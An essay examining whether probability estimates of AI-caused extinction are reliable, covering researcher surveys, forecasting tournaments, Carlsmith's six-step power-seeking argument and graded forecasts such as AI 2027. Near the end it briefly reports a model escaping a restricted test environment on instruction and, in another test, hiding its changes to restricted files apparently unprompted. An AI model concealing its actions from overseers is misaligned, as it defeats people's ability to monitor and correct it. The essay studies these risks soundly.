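The experiments on cheating agents don't give a probability of extinction, so people turn to experts' estimates, of which Hubinger's 10% is the best known. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against relying on such estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deriving it from a theory they both trust, or by showing a record of good judgement on similar questions. In their view, AI extinction estimates can't be justified in any of these ways.

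### Past cases and tested theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. These drivers are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Asteroid risk is harder to estimate because nobody has observed an impact big enough to threaten humanity. But scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

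AI has no clear precedent. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

The critics are right that human extinction has no precedent, but some steps in the argument do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers how people might respond to early failures of AI control. He points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power. But climate change is still getting worse, he notes, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about climate change in the 1980s. Such precedents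 can inform a forecast, but the result depends largely on which one the forecaster chooses, since only the nuclear case gives reason to expect that people will correct their mistakes.

Some forecasters used guesses about the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor call those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones behind asteroid forecasts. METR's measurements have since given forecasts of AI ability a better basis, but no comparable measurements exist for loss of control, so estimates of extinction still depend mainly on judgement.

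### What AI researchers answered

The organisation AI Impacts ran the largest survey of such judgements. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, 15% of those they could reach. Some respondents saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

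| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. From the same data, one journalist could use the median to report that AI researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, and another could use the mean to report one in six.

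The table also contains a contradiction. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, since the first is included in the second. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave higher answers on average. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the disaster easier to believe, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

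Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap with confidence. They say such effects suggest that even combined answers are not an accurate guide.

The low response rate would bias the results if concerned researchers were more likely to reply. On a related question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from AI that surpasses people at everything. The share among all the researchers invited would be about 9% if none of those who didn't reply agreed, and about 94% if all of them did, though both extremes are implausible. Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in their invitations and offered $50 for taking part. Their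 checks found no large response bias.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results when people attend an event because of its subject. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median in the 40–60% range.

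Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder version of this among AI researchers, since many entered the field because they believed AI could change the world. But a researcher who came to think AI would probably kill everyone might also leave the field. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read them.

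### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by recruiting 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. From June to October they wrote out their reasoning, debated in teams and revised their estimates, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions.

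They did not agree. These are their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ about eightfold, but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. "Experts say 3%" therefore attributes to the group an estimate that most of its members did not hold.

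The dispute was only partly about when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap between them shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. The wording differed slightly and only about 20 AI experts answered, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after such AI exists, which better charts of AI progress would do little to resolve.

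Selection may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* add that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously.

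The announcement also reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. They may all believe that civilisation is fragile, which would be a legitimate reason for all three estimates. But the correlation suggests that much of a person's p(doom) comes from a general outlook rather than from evidence about AI.

### Why debate changed so little

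Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other. That would be odd if both sides were carefully weighing the same evidence. They think a better explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

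Some participants instead blame the format, recalling slow replies from anonymous teammates, hasty notes and far too many questions. A follow-up project addressed part of this complaint. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and each spent 25 to 100 hours on that subject alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group estimated a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics estimated 0.12%, and neither side moved far. Lack of effort is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement.

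The two groups' estimates were more than a hundredfold apart after the sceptics had heard the strongest arguments for danger and the worried group had heard the strongest arguments against it. Forecasters therefore can't claim that informed people converge on their numbers, and neither group can attribute the other's view to ignorance.

### Anchors and borrowed numbers

People without a firm estimate tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Karger and colleagues found an extreme case in a separate survey of college graduates. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events.

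AI researchers are used to working with probabilities and many had thought about the subject before, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Nobody has measured the difference, and even if it is large, their answers could still be unreliable. Tournament participants also received a list of earlier estimates. By one reader's count, four of the seven were exactly 5%. The highest was 10%, and one participant suspected that people treated it as the extreme view and avoided going above it.

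Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters can anchor on published medians, so that estimates converge without new evidence. In November 2026, for example, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher.

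Surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, filtered through training, and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist. A reader who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a published p(doom) may get the published numbers back.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. Each person gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical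 work.

| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These risks are conditional. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate a risk of roughly 6% by 2100. It would be wrong to report that the panel gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, and worse to call it a 10% chance of extinction.

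The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Events of that size would therefore do little to show whether people who expect catastrophe are right, because people who don't expect catastrophe also expect these smaller events.

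Nine months of rapid AI progress changed the panel's views only modestly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The two groups gave similar median dates, 2050 and 2047, for when AI will outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it does so this century.

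Wording can cause errors even in careful surveys. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute had to correct its account of one question. The question asked people to predict the panel's own later verdict, but the institute had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. It helps to check the question in any survey before relying on the headline.

### Carlsmith's six steps

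Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind his estimate, which survey answers leave out. He breaks the danger into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The systems he worries about outperform people at tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. The two right-hand columns of the table replace his numbers with invented ones for a more optimistic and a more pessimistic reader.

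| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 85% |
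| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **30%** |

The first total is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. The optimist lowers most of these numbers by 15 percentage points, and the pessimist raises them by 4 to 25 points. The resulting totals differ more than thirtyfold, yet few people could explain why they believe 40% rather than 25% or 65% for any of these premises.

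The calculation still helps show how much new evidence can change the estimate. The premises that companies can and will build such systems look much more likely now than when Carlsmith published his estimates in 2021. If both were certain, his total would rise only to 9.9%. A chart of AI progress could justify a higher total only if the progress also made the later premises more likely, for instance by leaving people less time to correct failures. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so he must have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, unless he was counting disasters that don't need all six.

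Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He offers them because "significant risk" means different things to different people, and a number makes it easier to see where they disagree. He also admits to a doubt that no premise captures, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

### Too many steps, or steps that go together

One objection is that splitting any argument into enough steps makes its conclusion look unlikely. People are reluctant to assign a step a probability as high as 98%, so they choose something in the middle. Someone who gives every step 70% gets a total of 34% with three steps, 12% with six and 1.4% with twelve, even if all three versions describe the same danger. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six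 stages. An even chance at each stage gives a total below 2%, but Trump won.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make. A long list of alternative routes to disaster pushes the estimate up. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one leading to disaster, and a worried writer can always add more. To address the first problem, Carlsmith redid his estimate with fewer premises and restated it in terms of things going well, then adjusted the numbers until the versions agreed. This is a sensible consistency check, but every version came from his own intuitions.

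Another objection is that the steps aren't independent. Carlsmith's multiplication doesn't require them to be, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people may struggle to keep those assumptions in mind when estimating the later probabilities. Someone who supposes that safe AI is much harder to build should become more worried about every later step, but may forget to adjust those estimates.

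Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the premises about safe versions, damage and disempowerment have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it is easy, the probabilities are 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 10%. But the chance that all three premises are true is 44% in the hard case and 0.4% in the easy case, which averages 22%. With his other premises unchanged, his overall estimate would be 11% instead of 5%.

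This shows how large the error could be, but not that Carlsmith made it. He lists it among his possible biases and may have allowed for it. Anyone repeating the exercise can check for it by asking, after each premise, how likely the remaining premises would seem if they had just read in the news that this one was true.

### Why the numbers can hardly be scored

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right. Suppose one person gives AI extinction within a century a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If the century passes safely, the first person gave a 99% chance to what happened and the second gave it 90%. The ratio is 1.1, so an observer who started with no preference between them would favour the first by only 52 to 48. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 such centuries.

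A forecaster's good record on other questions is weaker support for their extinction estimates than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. They conclude that nobody could detect a tendency to overestimate rare events.

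That conclusion is too strong. Their figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that few of the questions concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability between 0% and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Roughly five of the events would happen, while the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten. Researchers could run such a test. An employee of the institute says in the comments on the tournament's announcement that it has begun a project on forecasting low probabilities.

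Even so, the test would measure general skill at estimating the probability of rare events, and a person who estimates lightning deaths well may know nothing about superintelligence. *Is it so much to ask*, which reviews attempts to forecast existential risk, also notes that there is little evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament questions with known answers was unrelated to people's long-range risk estimates.

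Because the outcomes won't be known for a long time, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. This would be good evidence for the lower estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the distant future well, but nobody can yet confirm that they do. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

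### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these particular probabilities have no adequate basis, though they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. Judging by the surveys, they are largely right. The median doubles when the question names a cause, and estimates differ by up to 48-fold even within the middle half of the experts, so the surveys can't support a claim that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

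But as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The reader asked how they can then say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate it. They say there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a political view, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

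A policymaker who declines to give a probability may still act on an implied one. Suppose a minister turns down a $1 billion measure that would certainly prevent a possible loss of $1 trillion. If the minister is comparing expected costs, the decision makes sense only if the loss has less than a 0.1% chance of happening. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also implies a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, and they remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. That puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%, a surprisingly definite figure for a quantity they consider impossible to estimate. However, the threshold only concerns who counts as a techno-optimist, and they don't offer it as their estimate of the risk.

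The remaining defence is that broad agreement is informative even when the individual numbers aren't. Shendruk rejects this, arguing that combining expert predictions turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and AI researchers may well share several. But the superforecasters were a more sceptical group with different habits, and their median was still about 1 in 260. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various risks.

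These results make it hard to argue that only people inside the AI industry, or people who have misunderstood the technology, take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero and all participants had seen the same list of earlier estimates.

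## How past forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction, but both sides of the argument have made other forecasts whose dates have passed. Critics such as Recht point to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and the World3 computer model. Ehrlich's forecasts were quite different from World3's, and only his have clearly failed.

### *The Population Bomb* and World3

The mass starvation that Ehrlich's 1968 book predicted for the 1970s did not happen. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) cites figures showing that grain production per person in developing countries had risen by about 20% since 1970.

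A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the World3 model and published its results in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. World3 simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 using five main parts that all affect one another: population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, industry grows exponentially because it builds more industry. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but only after decades, so the economy can grow well past a sustainable level before anyone notices.

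In the model, growth turns into collapse as resources run down. Mining and drilling take 5% of the world's industrial capital until about half the resources are gone. The remaining deposits are poorer and harder to reach, so the share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left. That leaves 40% of the capital for everything else, down from 95%. Food production and health services decline, and then population does.

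In the "standard run", which continues the patterns of 1900 to 1970, growth lasts into the early 21st century and collapse comes around the middle of the century. Assuming much better technology only delays the collapse, but also assuming deliberate limits on family size and industrial output prevents it.

Turner shows that the book did not predict collapse by 2000, though many critics, and even the United Nations Environment Programme, have claimed it did. He compared the model with data from 1970 to 2000, which its makers could not have used, and found that the standard run fitted best. By 2000 it was within about 5% of the data on food per person and within 15% on industrial output per person. Population also matched closely, but partly by luck, because birth and death rates both fell faster than in the model and the errors cancelled out.

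A later comparison shows how little such a match reveals about collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, checked ten variables against four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model and counted how often each scenario was the closest fit, including ties:

| Scenario | What happens later this century | Times closest to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
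| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Twice the resources and very rapid technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| The same, with deliberate limits on growth | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

The two scenarios that end in collapse were closest to the data ten times, the same number as the two that don't. Herrington explains that the scenarios barely diverge before 2020, and calls the findings inconclusive on whether a collapse will follow. The team had also recalibrated the model to newer data by then, so part of the match was not a forecast. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model again and still found a collapse, with higher peaks that came a few years later.

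The parts of World3 that cause the collapse are the hardest to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out that researchers can't easily compare its measures of resources and lasting pollution with available data. In Herrington's comparison, the standard run's pollution was 20% too low on one measure and 59% too high on another. Economists such as Robert Solow also objected that the model had no prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and encourage people to find substitutes. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run had assumed, and now expects pollution to end growth instead.

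World3 is a poor example of a failed computer forecast, because the date it projected for collapse hasn't arrived. But it supports the narrower criticism of AI forecasts that a model can follow growth well for thirty years and still provide almost no evidence about the disaster it projects at the end.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to compare with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule.

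| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months (including China) | 0–2 months |

The miss on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, is larger than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the team made the prediction. The score then rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

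The score for time horizons depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from the team's April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph on the scenario's website.

AI sped up research much less than AI 2027 had forecast. By the end of 2025, the team thought AI was speeding up software research about as much as it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. This was mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so it doesn't mean AI had stopped improving. But the scenario's later events depend on this speed-up, and the team had set its starting value too high.

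The overall grade also depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do. This gave a lower score of between 58% and 66%.

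In their next update, in August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of progress to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench miss was one of those, so some of the improvement may come from the change in what they counted. They also acknowledged that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter was "more of a miss" than the one before it. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI, which had not increased according to a survey.

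Some of the scenario's correct predictions were easy to make. For instance, it describes companies training models to follow a written specification, which Lifland and Kokotajlo say companies were already doing when they published it.

The forecasters use the grade to adjust their forecasts. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, and at 65% of the pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, AI would automate coding by mid-2027, so the choice between the two grades moves that milestone by only a few months. A bigger uncertainty is whether the later chapters are wrong by the same proportion as the early ones, because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development, which had barely begun in the period they graded.

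### Grades from outside

People outside the team have reached broadly similar verdicts using looser methods. *AI 2027 Tracker*, created by someone who works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection to the project, covers 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead and ten as on track, which together make up 51% of the total. Another four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The tracker has no category for failed predictions, so a missed deadline counts only as "behind".

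*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in autumn 2025 that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. That is too generous, because the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

The forecasting company FutureSearch is only partly an outsider, since its staff contributed to the original timelines forecast. They had expected superhuman coders in about 2032, later than in the scenario. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, written a year after the scenario, found many parallels with real events and moved that estimate up to 2031. For example, a leading AI company in the scenario decides not to release a powerful model, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

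Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence or their jobs inside the leading company in 2027. FutureSearch compares this to the US defence secretary declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, a designation that a judge blocked. Both involve politics and AI safety, but a government's dispute with a company differs from a purge inside one. FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

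Supporters also point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. The scenario is impressive for its date, but Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and he describes the scenario's accuracy without scoring it.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, makes predictions that people can check within about a year and later marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. According to the report's *Predictions* (2026), its ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits, so a fixed rule for partials would make such results easier to compare. The report grades its own forecasts, but it publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute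 individual marks.

### Who underestimated AI

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
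|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more than the experts. The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same surprise about how fast language models would improve. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a little under 4 to 1.

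The experts may have done better partly because specialists expect a lot from their own technology. Those high expectations made them less accurate on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions.

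Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the trend. This gives some support to forecasting from charts, although the rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

A more recent test is the AI 2025 forecasting survey, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

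| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
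| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents were unusually worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly, yet they underestimated AI revenue by almost half. The starting figure was out of date, which explains some of the error, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern.

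People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later, which is the result most relevant to the larger dispute. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for much longer timelines than Lifland because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards full automation.

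### How the sceptics did

Sceptics are harder to grade because they give dates less often. No test result can disprove a claim that language models will never truly reason. But several sceptics who said that a particular ability was far away have been wrong by a wide margin. Two examples are Pinker's doubts about arithmetic and exponential progress, which Alexander criticised.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a more detailed list posted on LessWrong in 2025, predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem more than a year before that date, which refutes the prediction if mathematics counts as science. Sceptics weren't the only ones who got this wrong, since a co-author of *AI 2027* had agreed with the prediction.

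*My AI Predictions for 2027* also says that AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, substantially speed up software projects, or take a large number of jobs outside a few fields. These predictions remain open. The one about software projects looks doubtful if METR is right about Anthropic, but the deadline is still a year away.

Low scores on new tests can also mislead people about the future. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. The March result accurately measured the models of the time, but anyone who concluded from it that AI was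 years away from solving the puzzles was wrong within eight months.

The slower version of METR's trend, which uses the long-run average and leaves out the recent speed-up, has also given predictions that were too low. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the best system a year later would have had a horizon of about six hours, which is below even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

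In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model that forecast advanced AI from estimates of the brain's computing power. nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate calculation depended on one or two uncertain inputs. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review in which Alexander found that Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. That one input threw off the whole estimate, as nostalgebraist had warned it could. But nostalgebraist was wrong about the direction, because correcting the input makes advanced AI arrive sooner, and most critics of such models expect the opposite.

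Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Some famous ones were. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ them in large numbers. But Ball's claim doesn't fit the 2025 survey, where 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience of AI and the median forecast was close on several benchmarks. Insiders seem to be better at predicting AI's scores a year ahead than at predicting when it will replace a profession.

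### From a good record to a catastrophe

The *AI 2027* predictions graded so far all concern events before the scenario splits into two endings, extinction and survival. Even a perfect score would therefore support both endings equally, just as thirty years of good data couldn't distinguish the collapse in the World3 model from a gentle decline.

A good forecasting record should still change a reader's estimate of the total risk, because it bears on when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a reader thinks powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1.5%. If the reader raises the chance of arrival to 80% because of the forecasters' record, the total becomes 4%. A forecaster who also puts arrival at 80%, but puts the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 50%, gets a total of 40%. Success at predicting benchmark scores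 gives the reader no reason to adopt that 50% estimate.

Some of the graded predictions seem more directly related to catastrophe. *AI 2027 Tracker* finds that risks are arriving earlier than the scenario predicted and abilities later. Its main example is that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before the fictional Agent-2 was due to. But finding flaws is also an ability, and a model can have it without any tendency to misuse it. FutureSearch cites a test in which Mythos escaped from a restricted environment, but the researchers had told it to try. In another test, Mythos hid its changes to restricted files, apparently without being told to, which is better evidence of misalignment. One commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that nobody can score a claim that a model is "aligned" the way they can score a benchmark prediction, at least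 until something goes wrong.

Recht discounts the record because he thinks the predictions are companies' own targets. But a forecast is correct if the event happens on time, whatever caused it. Someone who predicts from the builder's plans that a railway will open in 2030 is right if it opens that year. The same would be true if *AI 2027* had encouraged companies to hurry, although its authors would then share some responsibility for the result.

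If his theory is right and the scenario mostly copied companies' plans, its forecasts should be most accurate about things that companies control. The record partly fits. Spending on computing power was mostly on schedule, while the predictions about China and public opinion missed. But the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the scenario's clearest misses, even though Epoch AI notes that companies optimise their models for this benchmark and that some people's job is to raise the score.

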